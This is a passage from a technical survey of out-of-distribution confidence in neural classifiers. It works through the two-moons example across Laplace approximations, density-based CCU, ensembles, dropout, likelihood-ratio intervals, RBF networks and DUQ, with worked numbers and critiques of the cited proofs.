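| 105 | 105 | 110.25 | 0.005 |
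| 200 | 200 | 400 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |

The extra class abruptly overtakes the moon class at t = 100. Before that, the classifier is more confident at 50 units than at 10, like a network without the extra class. With a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the two logits would cross at t = 2. The squares determine what happens in the limit, but PreLoad still needs training on outside points to make the extra logit large enough close to the data. In a one-dimensional example, Rashid and colleagues used uniform noise for this.

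The paper proves two results about inputs multiplied by a growing factor. The first is that, for any network with finite weights, the probability of an original class cannot tend to 1. This guarantee is weak, because the probability could still tend to 0.999. The second is that, for ReLU networks and almost all inputs, the extra class eventually has the highest probability, and the proof shows that this probability tends to 1.

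The second theorem assumes that the matrix of slopes for the last hidden layer never has two identical rows. This fails in any region where two of those units are off, since both rows are then zero, and such regions are common. The proof requires only that at least one unit in the last hidden layer keeps growing along the ray. In the worked network with three hidden units, even this condition fails along the ray straight down from (0.5, 0), because all three units are off. The extra logit then stays at b along the whole ray, and the probabilities of the two original classes also stay constant.

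When a model has a third class, a confidence map should show the higher of the two moon probabilities, which falls to 0 far from the moons instead of 0.5. PreLoad gives the extra class a probability near 1 there, so a plot of the highest of all three probabilities would look like overconfidence. Dividing the two moon probabilities by their sum would bring the original overconfidence back, because the gap between their logits still grows with distance.

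### Building the outside distribution into the classifier

The best solution to the outside-point loss has low confidence wherever outside points are much denser than moon points. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, build that formula into the classifier instead of hoping that a network will learn it. Their method, called Certified Certain Uncertainty or CCU, has three parts, which they train together: an ordinary softmax network, a density model for the training data and a density model for the outside points. For two classes, the output is

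p(y | x) = (p_net(y | x) · p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x) / 2) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)).

The expression has the same form as before, with the network's probability in place of η. It also matches the earlier calculation, in which a rare background source lowers the correct confidence to 0.5 within a unit of the arcs. Using p_net alone as the output and dropping the density terms from the loss recovers the training loss with a uniform target. The formula only mixes the network's probabilities with equal ones, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

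Both density models are sums of Gaussians. Meinke and Hein avoid more powerful generative models because some of those assign high density to inputs far from their training data, and their behavior there is hard to control. A Gaussian's density far away depends mainly on its width, and CCU requires every outside Gaussian to be wider than every inside one. During training, Meinke and Hein force the outside widths to be at least twice the largest inside width.

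A small example shows why this works. One inside Gaussian of width 1 and one outside Gaussian have the same centre in the plane, λ = 1, and the network is completely certain everywhere. The combined confidence is then as high as it can be.

| Distance from the centre | Confidence, outside width 2 | Confidence, outside width 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
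| 4 | 0.505 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.5002 | 0.5002 |

Even if the network's logits grow without limit, the result is the same, because p_net can't exceed 1 and its weight in the formula shrinks like e^(−ct²) for some positive c. A narrow outside Gaussian limits the confidence near the data to 0.90. If the inside Gaussian were wider than the outside one, its share would grow with distance and the network's high confidence far from the data would return.

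Meinke and Hein prove the general version. For any ε, they give an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/M, where M is the number of classes. With two classes and ε = 0.02, the confidence beyond that distance is at most 0.51. The theorems for PreLoad give no such distance. Meinke and Hein's result also holds for any kind of network and in every direction, without the exceptions for particular rays.

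A second result bounds the confidence over a ball of inputs. It combines the highest inside density possible in the ball with the lowest outside density, even though they may occur at different points. In the example with outside width 2, the bound for a ball of radius 1 centred five units out is 0.554, while the highest confidence possible in the ball is 0.505. The bound is loose, but it covers every point in the ball, which sampling along rays cannot do.

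Meinke and Hein map classifier confidence on a toy dataset in the plane. With their method, confidence is high close to the training data, and the class probabilities are nearly equal far away. Their plain network is confident everywhere except very near the decision boundary, which has a similar shape in both maps.

For two moons, the guarantee of low confidence far from the data would hold with almost any model of the training data's density, but low confidence in the gap between the moons requires an accurate one. A single Gaussian fitted to the upper moon has its centre at about (0, 0.64), in the empty space between the top of that moon and the tip of the other, so it would assign a high density to the gap. A few dozen small Gaussians can follow the arcs. Rashid and colleagues object that modelling the density of the data is harder than classifying it. Modelling density is easy in two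 dimensions, so a good confidence map on two moons is weak evidence that the density model will also work on images.

### Generated points and a numerical floor

*UQGAN* trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into points, to produce outside points separately for each class, rather than using a box. One part of the generator's loss is lower for points that resemble the class, and another is lower for points that the classifier assigns outside the class. The generated points form a shell close around each moon. A further loss term spreads them over different directions so that they don't all collect on one side.

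The classifier has a separate output for each class, which estimates whether a point belongs to that class. Both outputs can be low, so the classifier can assign a point to neither moon. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score combines the outputs, and the entropy of the resulting class probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty.

*UQGAN* reports two-moons runs at two noise levels. When the moons are well separated, the OOD score is high along the boundary because the gap contains generated points but no data. With more noise, the OOD score there falls and the aleatoric uncertainty rises. Together, the two scores distinguish a boundary region without data from one where the classes overlap.

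Far from both moons, the aleatoric values are high because of the numerical floor described earlier, which keeps the logarithms finite. For example, suppose that without the floor, the two class estimates at some point are 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁰. Dividing each by their sum gives the first class a probability of 0.99999999, and the entropy is close to 0. If the code raises any estimate below 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸, the two estimates become equal, both class probabilities are 0.5, and the entropy rises to its maximum of 0.693.

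An entropy map on its own would then look ideal, with certainty on the moons and uncertainty far away, although the uncertainty comes from the floor, a constant in the code. The remedy in *UQGAN* is to check the OOD score first and ignore the aleatoric value wherever that score is high. The floor hardly affects the OOD score, because in the illustration the estimated chance of belonging to the data is tiny with or without it. A researcher can also test any method that has such a constant by repeating the map with a smaller one. If the uncertain area then starts farther out, the constant is producing it.

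## Testing Bayesian methods and ensembles

Many settings of a network's weights fit the moons equally well, but some of them predict opposite classes at (10, 10). Ordinary training keeps one setting, while Bayesian methods and ensembles average the predictions of many networks. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree, without requiring training points far from the moons. How far confidence falls depends on how evenly the networks split between the two classes.

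### The Laplace approximation

The prior of a Bayesian neural network is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Multiplying it by the probability of the training labels under each setting of the weights gives, after rescaling, the posterior. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

p(class | x, data) = average of p(class | x, w), with weights w drawn from the posterior.

Training with weight decay finds only the peak of the posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that ignoring the spread around that peak is the main cause of overconfidence far from the data.

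Even a small network's posterior has no usable formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and the curvature of the loss at that point determines the width. For a single weight, the variance is

1/(1/P + H),

where P is the prior variance and H is the second derivative of the summed training loss. With P = 1 and H = 99, the variance is 0.01. With H = 0 it stays at 1, because the data does not constrain the weight at all.

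The method can account for missing data through hidden units that are off at every training point. Such a unit's output weight has no effect on the training loss, so H = 0 for that weight and it keeps its full prior variance. Where the unit switches on beyond the moons, that variance makes the logit gap uncertain.

The Laplace approximation works on a trained network without retraining it. The version that needs the least computation, last-layer Laplace, treats only the output weights as uncertain and keeps the hidden layers fixed.

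### The softened gap

With Gaussian weights, the signed logit gap g at a given input is also Gaussian, with mean m and variance v. This is exact when only the last layer is uncertain and approximate when all layers are. The predicted probability is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−g)) over this Gaussian, which has no closed form, so Kristiadi and colleagues use an old three-step approximation.

1. Replace 1/(1 + e^(−g)) with Φ(√(π/8)·g), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The factor √(π/8) makes the two curves equally steep at zero.
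2. Average over g. Φ(√(π/8)·g) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable ε is below √(π/8)·g, so the average is the chance that √(π/8)·g − ε is positive. That difference is Gaussian with mean √(π/8)·m and variance 1 + (π/8)v, which gives Φ(√(π/8)·m / √(1 + (π/8)v)).
3. Undo the replacement in the first step.

The result is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with the softened gap

z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v).

The denominator is always positive, so z and m have the same sign. The averaged classifier therefore predicts the same classes as the original network and has the same decision boundary. Kristiadi and colleagues stress that this preserves accuracy.

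Along a ray, a ReLU network eventually stays in one linear region, where m = s·t + q. The gap's slope is uncertain because the weights are. If the slope has standard deviation k, the gap at distance t has a standard deviation of about k·t, and v grows like k²t². The numerator and the denominator of z then both grow in proportion to t, so z levels off at

s / (k·√(π/8)) ≈ 1.6 · s/k.

The table shows the confidence for a mean slope of 1 and q = 0, with four levels of uncertainty about the slope.

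| Distance t | k = 0 (plain network) | k = 0.25 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.981 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The limit is below 1 whenever the slope is uncertain, but it can be far from 0.5. A limit of 0.51 would require k to be about 40 times the mean slope.

The exact average also has a simple limit. Far from the training data, almost every network drawn from the Gaussian gives a probability near 0 or 1, so the average approaches the share of networks with positive slope, Φ(s/k). This limit is 0.84 for k = 1 and 0.69 for k = 2, close to the approximation. For k = 0.25 the limit is 0.99997, but the approximation gives 0.998, which overstates the probability of the other class about fiftyfold.

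### The bound for the last layer

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that being uncertain about the last layer alone is enough to keep the confidence away from 1. Let μ be the vector of trained output weights and λ_min the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction of weight space. As an input x moves outward along a ray from the origin, the limit of the confidence is at most

1/(1 + e^(−B)), with B = ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ_min).

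A companion theorem covers uncertainty in all layers. It has the same form, with an extra factor for how strongly the slopes depend on the weights. Both theorems apply to two-class ReLU networks and use the softened gap instead of the exact average.

The last-layer bound holds at every input, including the training points. If h is the vector of hidden outputs at an input, |m| is at most ‖μ‖·‖h‖ and v is at least λ_min·‖h‖², so |z| is below B. If the classifier's confidence is 0.99 anywhere on the moons, the bound on its confidence must therefore be above 0.99. The theorem rules out a confidence that tends to 1, but it doesn't show that the classifier is less confident far from its training data than on it.

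A network without biases is more confident far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence in such a network eventually approaches its limit from below. The hidden outputs at δx are δ times those at x, so the softened gap grows with δ along the whole ray, and scaling up a training point always raises the network's confidence. A drop in confidence outside the data therefore depends on the biases, which allow other units to switch on along the ray.

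### Choosing the prior variance

A larger prior variance P lowers confidence everywhere, including on the moons, while a P near zero gives nearly the same predictions as the plain network. The weight decay used in training implies a value for P, but researchers often choose P after training instead.

Choosing the P that gives the highest probability to the labels of validation points is not enough, because those points lie close to the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add a second set of inputs, uniform noise over the input space, and maximise

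average log-probability of the correct validation labels + λ · average entropy on the noise,

with λ = 0.25. The method does use points outside the data after all, but only to choose a single number. That choice is less tied to a sampling box than the training in Outlier Exposure. If the noise reaches the part of a ray where z has levelled off, the confidence there is also the confidence at any greater distance.

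P still has to serve two purposes. The curvature of the loss for the last layer is a sum over training points, each weighted by p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. Five hundred points have a total weight of about 5 at p = 0.99, but only 0.05 at p = 0.9999. After long training, the data therefore constrain the output weights very little by this measure. The Gaussian is then wide, and P has to be small to keep the network confident on the moons themselves.

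### Experiments with Gaussian clusters and two moons

Kristiadi and colleagues run a toy experiment on Gaussian clusters in the plane, one per class, with two-class and multi-class versions. The network has three layers of 20 ReLU units. They compare the plain network, temperature scaling, the last-layer Laplace approximation and an all-layer version, and draw the two-class maps at two zoom levels.

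The plain network is confident everywhere except near the decision boundary. Temperature scaling is in a way worse, because it lowers confidence on the training data but leaves it high far away. The last-layer approximation is confident close to the clusters and uncertain elsewhere, and it leaves the boundary unchanged. With the all-layer version, the confident regions fit more tightly around the data.

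Their plot shows the gap and the confidence against the scaling factor δ. The plain network's gap keeps rising, while the softened gap becomes constant beyond a finite δ and confidence stays high at δ = 1, on the clusters themselves. The plot supports the derivation, and the maps show that the limit can be low enough to be useful when P is well chosen. But round clusters are an easy case because a straight line separates them. Their image classifiers also became less confident on scaled noise.

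A Laplace approximation can also fail on two moons by being too uncertain. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) used 300 points at σ = 0.1 and a two-layer tanh network with 50 hidden units. One baseline had high entropy almost everywhere, and another had raised entropy over large regions. The paper's method replaces the plain Gaussian with a distribution that follows the curved valley of well-fitting weights. Its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 inside each moon, and its entropy was high along the boundary and far from the data. The result shows that the shape of the approximation can matter as much as the decision to average, but it is limited evidence about the limits for ReLU networks because tanh units are bounded.

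The dependence on architecture remains even with better sampling. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* sampled weights without assuming a Gaussian posterior, but its ReLU networks stayed confident well outside the two-moons data before their uncertainty rose, and its sigmoid networks stayed overconfident even far away. The thesis concludes that an existing design needs small changes as well as a distribution over its weights.

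### Infinitely many ReLU features

The softened gap levels off because m and √v both grow like t. If v grew faster than t², z would shrink to zero and the confidence would fall to 0.5. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, by the same three researchers, gets this faster growth by adding infinitely many ReLU units.

The construction is easiest to see on a line. Place units max(0, x − c) at regular intervals along the positive axis, and give each an independent random output weight with mean zero. At a point x, only the units with c between 0 and x are on, and each adds a variance proportional to (x − c)². As the spacing shrinks and the weight variances shrink with it, the total variance becomes

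a · ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = a·x³/3,

where a sets the overall scale. Both the number of active units and their individual contributions grow with distance, which gives the third power. A mirrored set of units covers the negative axis. With several input coordinates, the method averages the variances from each.

The random function these units define is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The method adds this function to the logits of a trained Bayesian network. The function has mean zero, so m does not change. But v now grows like t³, so z shrinks like 1/√t and the confidence tends to 0.5. The paper proves that with C classes, every class probability tends to 1/C as any input other than the origin is scaled up. The proof assumes a network linearised around its trained weights and a multi-class version of the softened gap.

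The approach to 0.5 can be slow, as it is if we add 0.01t³ to the variance in the earlier example with s = 1 and k = 0.25.

| Distance t | Confidence without the extension | Confidence with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.62 |
| Limit | 0.998 | 0.5 |

The confidence drops below 0.51 only at about 159,000 units. A coefficient of 1 instead of 0.01 would reduce that distance to about 1,600 but also add noticeable uncertainty on the data.

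The added variance is zero at the origin, so the data should be centred there. If the centre of the moons, (0.5, 0.25), becomes the origin, the variance at (10, 10) is more than 500 times that at the outer tip of the lower moon. The method can therefore distinguish the moons from distant points quite well, but it adds no variance at the empty centre between the moons.

To improve behaviour closer to the data, the researchers also placed the same infinite features on the hidden layers. Nearby inputs can have very different hidden outputs, and the region of low variance then fits more closely around the data. The scale a again needed tuning. Tuning it on validation labels alone tended to leave the classifier overconfident outside the data, so the researchers also tried a version with noise images. This version detected unfamiliar images better but was slightly less well calibrated on familiar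 ones.

### When the members of an ensemble agree

Far along a ray, each ReLU network in a deep ensemble gives one class a probability near 1, so the average probability of a class is close to the share of networks that predict it. With five networks, the ensemble's confidence tends to 0.6, 0.8 or 1 in almost every direction.

If the five members split four to one, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.50 out of a possible 0.69. Each member alone has an entropy near zero, so all of this uncertainty counts as epistemic. If all five agree, the entropy and the disagreement are both zero, as they are on the moons. Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities would lose the benefit, because the average of linear logit gaps is also linear.

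On two moons, the ensemble members share the training data and must all separate the same arcs, so their boundaries tend to leave the data in similar directions. If those directions spread over 20 degrees at each end of the boundary, the ensemble is uncertain in two wedges that cover 11% of all directions. This improves on a single network, whose uncertain band has a constant width and so covers a smaller share of directions farther from the data. In the other 89% of directions, however, the members agree and the confidence still tends to 1 with distance.

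Regression can give too favourable an impression of ensembles. Five ReLU members with slopes from 1 to 5 predict values between 10 and 50 at t = 10, and between 100 and 500 at t = 100, so their disagreement grows with distance. If the same numbers are logit gaps in a classifier, softmax turns them all into confidences above 0.9999, and the ensemble reports almost no uncertainty. When the gaps are this large, the members' predicted probabilities differ noticeably only if the gaps differ in sign.

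Even in regression, disagreement between ensemble members may stop growing as inputs move away from the training data. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. When the material was extremely compressed, the ensemble's uncertainty fell even though the models were extrapolating further. One suspected cause is the networks' tanh units, whose outputs had saturated. The study concludes that ensemble uncertainty can signal that a model is extrapolating, but does not reliably indicate how far.

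### Dropout

Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages the outputs of many passes through the network. Each pass uses a thinned ReLU network with its own slope along a ray, so the confidence again approaches the share of passes that agree on the class as the input moves farther along the ray.

All the passes share one set of trained weights, which limits how much they can differ. Suppose 20 units in the last hidden layer contribute equally to a total slope of 1, and each pass drops 20% of them and scales up the rest. The slope then has a standard deviation of 0.11, and almost no pass reverses its sign. If instead ten units contribute 0.3 each and ten contribute −0.2 each, the total is still 1 but the standard deviation is 0.57. About 4% of passes then predict the other class, so the limiting confidence is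 about 0.96. Dropout therefore produces strong disagreement only where large contributions nearly cancel, which is typically close to the original decision boundary.

### What *Know Your Limits* proves

In *Know Your Limits*, Dennis Ulmer and Giovanni Cinà study several ReLU networks as one coordinate of an input grows without limit and the others stay fixed. Each network eventually enters a last linear region, where its logits are Vx + a. Their theorem is that, if no network's V contains a zero in this region, four measures of uncertainty approach fixed values: the highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and the mutual information. In the proof, they show that the gradient of each measure with respect to the input tends to zero.

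The proof needs the two logits to have different slopes in the growing coordinate, and the condition that V has no zero entries does not guarantee this. Suppose the logits in the last region are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. V has no zero entries, but the signed gap is 2x₂, which stays the same as x₁ grows, so confidence remains sensitive to x₂ at any distance. The proof relies on both logits becoming infinite, but they can grow at the same rate. The paper does require different slopes for a separate result, which recovers Hein and colleagues' conclusion that a single network becomes certain of one class.

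With that repair, the theorem and the Laplace result agree that uncertainty reaches a plateau. Kristiadi and colleagues show that averaging over Gaussian weights keeps confidence on the plateau below 100%, but the theorem in *Know Your Limits* doesn't give the plateau's height for several networks. Five networks that split three to two settle at 97% of the maximum entropy. A constant level of uncertainty is a problem only if it is low, yet Ulmer and Cinà conclude that methods covered by their theorem cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. They do accept that the level seems to depend on how much the networks disagree, and they mention the Laplace approach as a possible way forward.

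Infinite features avoid the plateau because another unit always switches on farther along a ray. The ray therefore never enters a final linear region, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The two-moons maps in *Know Your Limits* show large, open-ended areas of constant certainty for a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble. These areas are less apparent for an anchored ensemble, which pulls each member towards its own random set of weights to keep the members different. This fits the explanation based on disagreement between members. However, the main figure uses mutual information for the anchored ensemble and the variance of the class probabilities for the ordinary one, so some of the contrast may come from the different measures.

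### Neural methods against Gaussian processes

Grefsrud and colleagues compared four neural methods with two Bayesian models that do not use neural networks. Their data is spread around the origin rather than along two moons, and the classes differ only in how their points' distances from the origin are distributed.

The neural methods were an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with an added loss term to promote disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs a distribution over class probabilities. With ReLU units, all four gave extreme class probabilities far from the data, except that the evidential method gave noisy estimates around 0.9 on one dataset. The Gaussian process classifier gave about 0.5 there, with high uncertainty, however much training data it had. The other Bayesian model, a Dirichlet process mixture that models the density of each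 class, also began near 0.5 but moved towards certainty as the training set grew, possibly because of numerical errors with very small densities.

A Gaussian process can return to 0.5 because its kernel, the function that determines how strongly the values at two points are related, decreases with distance. Far from the data, the training labels no longer influence the prediction. Haußmann and colleagues make the same point about their one-dimensional regression example, where the models' uncertainty bands differed visibly only outside the training interval. The kernel explicitly sets the behaviour away from the data, whereas in the neural methods that behaviour depends on the architecture, the training loss and the approximation to the posterior. Gaussian processes can also serve as the output layer of a deep network.

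Some of the extreme probabilities are correct on this data. In the second of Grefsrud and colleagues' two main datasets, the true log-odds of the more spread-out class are r/4 − 2.1 at distance r from the origin. They grow linearly, like the logit gap of a ReLU network, and reach about 23 at r = 100. Grefsrud and colleagues found that the neural methods matched the true probabilities almost perfectly in the tail of this dataset, while the Gaussian process was underconfident.

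Another of their tests checks whether a method's predictions reflect the data or just its architecture. They gave both classes the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the two ensembles and dropout gave probabilities that varied greatly with the direction and the training settings, which the identical classes can't explain. The evidential method gave 0.5 with some settings, but reported almost no uncertainty about that value. The Gaussian process also stayed near 0.5, although with more data its reported uncertainty fell close to zero everywhere.

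A search over network sizes, learning rates and weight decay did not fix the ReLU methods' overconfidence far from the data. Some settings gave moderate probabilities there, but those networks had learned the task badly. With tanh units, both ensembles and the evidential method sometimes became more uncertain far from the data without losing accuracy, though not consistently across datasets and training-set sizes.

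### Testing which answers the data allows

A researcher can try to make networks disagree instead of waiting for them to do so by chance. *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) does this with a method called DeepLR, which looks for every class probability that the network could give a chosen input while still fitting the training data well.

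DeepLR first copies the trained network and trains the copy to keep its old predictions on the training points but to predict class 1 at the chosen input. It trains a second copy towards class 0. Mixing the logits of the original and a copy in different proportions produces a range of predictions at the chosen input. For each one, the method computes

T = 2 · (log-likelihood of the original network − log-likelihood of the mixture)

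on the training data. The 95% confidence interval contains all predictions with T up to 3.84, the usual threshold for a test of one constraint. The log-likelihood may therefore fall by at most 1.92 in total.

Changing the prediction at a point on a moon also changes the predictions at many nearby training points, so T rises quickly and the interval is narrow. A unit that is active only beyond the moons could reverse the prediction at (10, 10) without affecting any training point, so the interval there can extend from 0 to 1.

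For their two-moons test, Sluijterman and colleagues drew 80 points with `make_moons` and trained a network for 500 epochs. It had three hidden layers of 30 ELUs, units that are linear for positive inputs like ReLUs but level off smoothly for negative ones. Far from the data, DeepLR gave intervals of [0, 1], while an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout gave very narrow intervals in the upper left and lower right of the map. The researchers attribute the ensemble's narrow intervals to members that all extrapolate in the same direction, and dropout's to a saturated output. Both explanations match what happens when the slopes share a sign.

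The intervals depend on the training procedure. In a one-dimensional example, stronger regularisation made them narrower because the copies were less free to change. The 95% level also depends on the assumptions that the network can represent the true class probabilities and that T follows its standard distribution. The overall pattern is probably more reliable than the exact level, since the prediction at (10, 10) can be reversed, which gives a wide interval under any reasonable threshold.

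Each interval requires training two more networks, so a map of 100 by 100 points would require 20,000, whereas an ensemble trains its members once and reuses them at every point. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore recommend their method for cases where a few predictions matter a lot, such as in medicine.

DeepLR also leaves the original prediction unchanged. The network may still give class 0 a probability of 0.9999 at (10, 10), with an interval of [0, 1] around it. A confidence map would look as overconfident as before, so a fair comparison has to plot the interval's width.

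## Testing networks that track distance from the data

A network can also directly measure how far each input is from stored reference points and become less certain as that distance grows. For two-dimensional inputs, a one-layer network of this kind has an explicit bound on its confidence. Deep networks usually measure distance between their internal features, so this approach works only if those features still reflect distance in the input.

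### The bound for radial basis functions

A radial basis function (RBF) unit stores a centre and responds strongly only to inputs near it. Hein and colleagues consider a network with one such unit at every training point x_l. Its logit for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where γ sets how quickly the responses fade and training determines the weights α_kl. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point and K the number of classes. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all units, and call the largest of these totals A. Theorem 3.2 says that every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

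r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

The proof bounds the difference between any two logits. Each unit's response is at most exp(−γr²), so this difference is at most A·exp(−γr²). The condition keeps it below ln(1 + Kε), so no class probability can exceed (1 + Kε)/K = 1/K + ε. The lower limit follows in the same way.

With two classes, a tolerance of 0.01, γ = 1 and A = 10, the required distance is √(ln(10 / ln 1.02)) ≈ √6.22, or about 2.5. At any point at least that far from every training point, the confidence is at most 0.51.

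| γ | A | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 25 |

Making the weights a hundred times larger adds only 0.8 units to the distance, so a long training run does little harm. The width of the units matters much more. With γ = 1, the theorem doesn't rule out high confidence between the moons, since the logits could still differ by 8.2 at 0.44 units from the nearest training point. With γ = 25, they could differ by at most 0.08, which gives a confidence of 0.52.

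Hein and colleagues wrote that finding a similar result for neural networks was a very important open problem. Meinke and Hein later obtained one with CCU, which adds density models to the network.

### Units that switch off completely

An RBF response fades but never reaches zero. Barbu and Mou (2021), in *The Compact Support Neural Network*, use a unit with the output

max(0, R − ‖x − w‖²),

which is exactly zero outside a ball of radius √R around w. The output layer has no bias, so wherever all units are off, both logits are 0 and the confidence is exactly 0.5.

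These units are hard to train from scratch, because a unit with no training point in its ball receives no gradient from the loss. Barbu and Mou therefore start with an ordinary ReLU network and bend its units gradually. Leaving out an optional bias, the output becomes

max(0, a(R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖²) + 2w·x),

where a rises from 0 to 1. At a = 0 this is an ordinary ReLU unit, and at a = 1 it is the ball unit. In between, the unit responds inside a ball centred on w/a with squared radius R + ‖w‖²(1/a² − 1).

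For small a, that ball is very large. With w = (0, 2), R = 1 and a = 0.1, its centre is 20 units above the origin and its radius is 19.9. Near the data, the ball looks like a half-plane, and the unit's output reaches 39.7 at the ball's centre. A bounded response therefore prevents high confidence far from the data only if the ball is also small.

For their two-moons test, Barbu and Mou scaled the data to the unit square and trained a network with 128 hidden units on 200 points for 2,000 epochs, raising a from 0 to 1 between epochs 100 and 1,600. In the final map, confidence is close to 1 near the training data and 0.5 almost everywhere else. The area of high confidence is already fairly small at a = 0.6. Training began with R = 0.02, which at a = 1 gives a ball of radius 0.14. On the original axes, that radius is roughly 0.4 units horizontally and 0.2 vertically.

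They also measured how well the network separated new points from the moons from 8,763 grid points more than 0.1 from the data. The grid extends beyond the data by only half the data's width on each side. This matters less than it would for a ReLU network, because the formula fixes the output outside the balls. However, a ball that drifts off the data during training may stay there and leave a small region of high confidence. With 128 units, a researcher can check for this by listing the centres and radii.

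At a = 0 the network had high training and test errors. Barbu and Mou's explanation is that an ordinary network of this size cannot fit the data. But smaller networks fit two moons well, so it is more likely that the network had too little training before they began increasing a.

### Several radial layers

A single RBF layer works well in the plane but has trouble with complex data, and stacking layers can make the network confident far from its training data. A layer outputs nearly the zero vector for any point far from all its centres, and the next layer can have a centre at zero. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* found that ordinary training places no early centres near one of the classes, so that class maps to zero, and a centre at zero in the last layer identifies it. The network then classifies the training data correctly, but it also maps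 every far-away point to zero and assigns it to that class with high confidence.

The paper's remedy, called a depression mechanism, uses a weak response in one layer to limit responses in the next. Each layer multiplies its responses by 1.05 times the number it receives from the previous layer, with this factor capped at 1, and passes on the largest result. If the strongest response in the first of three layers is 0.01, and no later response exceeds 1 before scaling, the final class scores can't rise above about 0.011, wherever the later centres are.

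In early trials, the network learned very wide units that responded almost everywhere, including far from the training data. The final version therefore scales down a unit's response as the unit widens beyond its initial width.

The dataset was a four-class version of the two moons, made by adding a copy of the two-class dataset shifted by two units in each direction. It had 1,000 training points and 500 test points. Each class has its own score between 0 and 1, so ideally every score is 0 far from the moons. A network with the depression mechanism and three layers of 50, 50 and 4 units classified more than 99.5% of both sets correctly and was confident only near the moons. Without the mechanism, the confident regions were much wider, and the network assigned points far from all four moons to one class with high confidence.

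The accuracy is too high for the stated noise of σ = 0.2. At that level, even the best possible classifier would misclassify about 3% of points from the standard two moons, or about 15 in 500. The actual noise may have been lower. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison between the two maps, which shows a clear difference far from the data.

The first layer works on the raw coordinates, so all its responses fade as a point moves away from the data in any direction. The main limitation is depth, because the warning numbers are mostly below 1 and multiplying them through many layers makes the training gradients vanish. For complex images, the paper places its layers on top of features from a pretrained network, so distance in the input matters only as far as those features preserve it.

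### Feature collapse

A network's features are the values it computes in its last hidden layer. Feature collapse occurs when distinct inputs have the same or nearly the same features. If (10, 10) has the same features as a point on the lower moon, no output layer can distinguish the two, even one that measures distance.

Classification training does little to make a network preserve information about distance from the data. To separate the moons, the network only has to compute which side of the boundary a point is on, and it can discard how far along the moon or how far outside the data the point is. Discarding information can even improve accuracy, because it makes the network ignore irrelevant variation.

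The usual safeguard is to require that the feature map h roughly preserves distances:

L₁·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·‖x − x′‖,

for every pair of inputs and some positive constants L₁ and L₂. Mathematicians call such a map bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

A network that preserves distances also needs an output layer that becomes less certain as the features move away from those of the training data. With an ordinary output layer, features that grow with distance make the logit gap grow, so the network becomes more confident.

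### Class centroids with a gradient penalty

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, or DUQ, is the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues tested on two moons. It stores one centroid e_c per class and compares it with the features f(x):

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nℓ²)).

Here W_c is a matrix learned for the class, n is the number of coordinates in the centroid, and ℓ is the length scale. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its certainty. The loss pushes K_c towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others. Each centroid is a running average of its class's transformed features.

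To prevent collapse, the loss includes a penalty at the training points,

λ · (‖∇(K₀ + K₁)‖² − 1)²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1, and it discourages both higher and lower sensitivity. A one-sided version penalises only gradients longer than 1, so it allows a completely flat function.

The two-moons model used 1,000 points at σ = 0.1, centroids with ten coordinates, ℓ = 0.3 and λ = 1. Its certainty was high on the crescents and low both away from them and in the gap between them. The baseline, a deep ensemble, had low certainty only along the decision boundary. Without the penalty, or with the one-sided penalty, DUQ's certainty was also high far from the data, in blobs that stuck out from the training region. This ablation is more informative than the comparison with the ensemble, because it changes only the penalty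 and plots the same measure of certainty each time.

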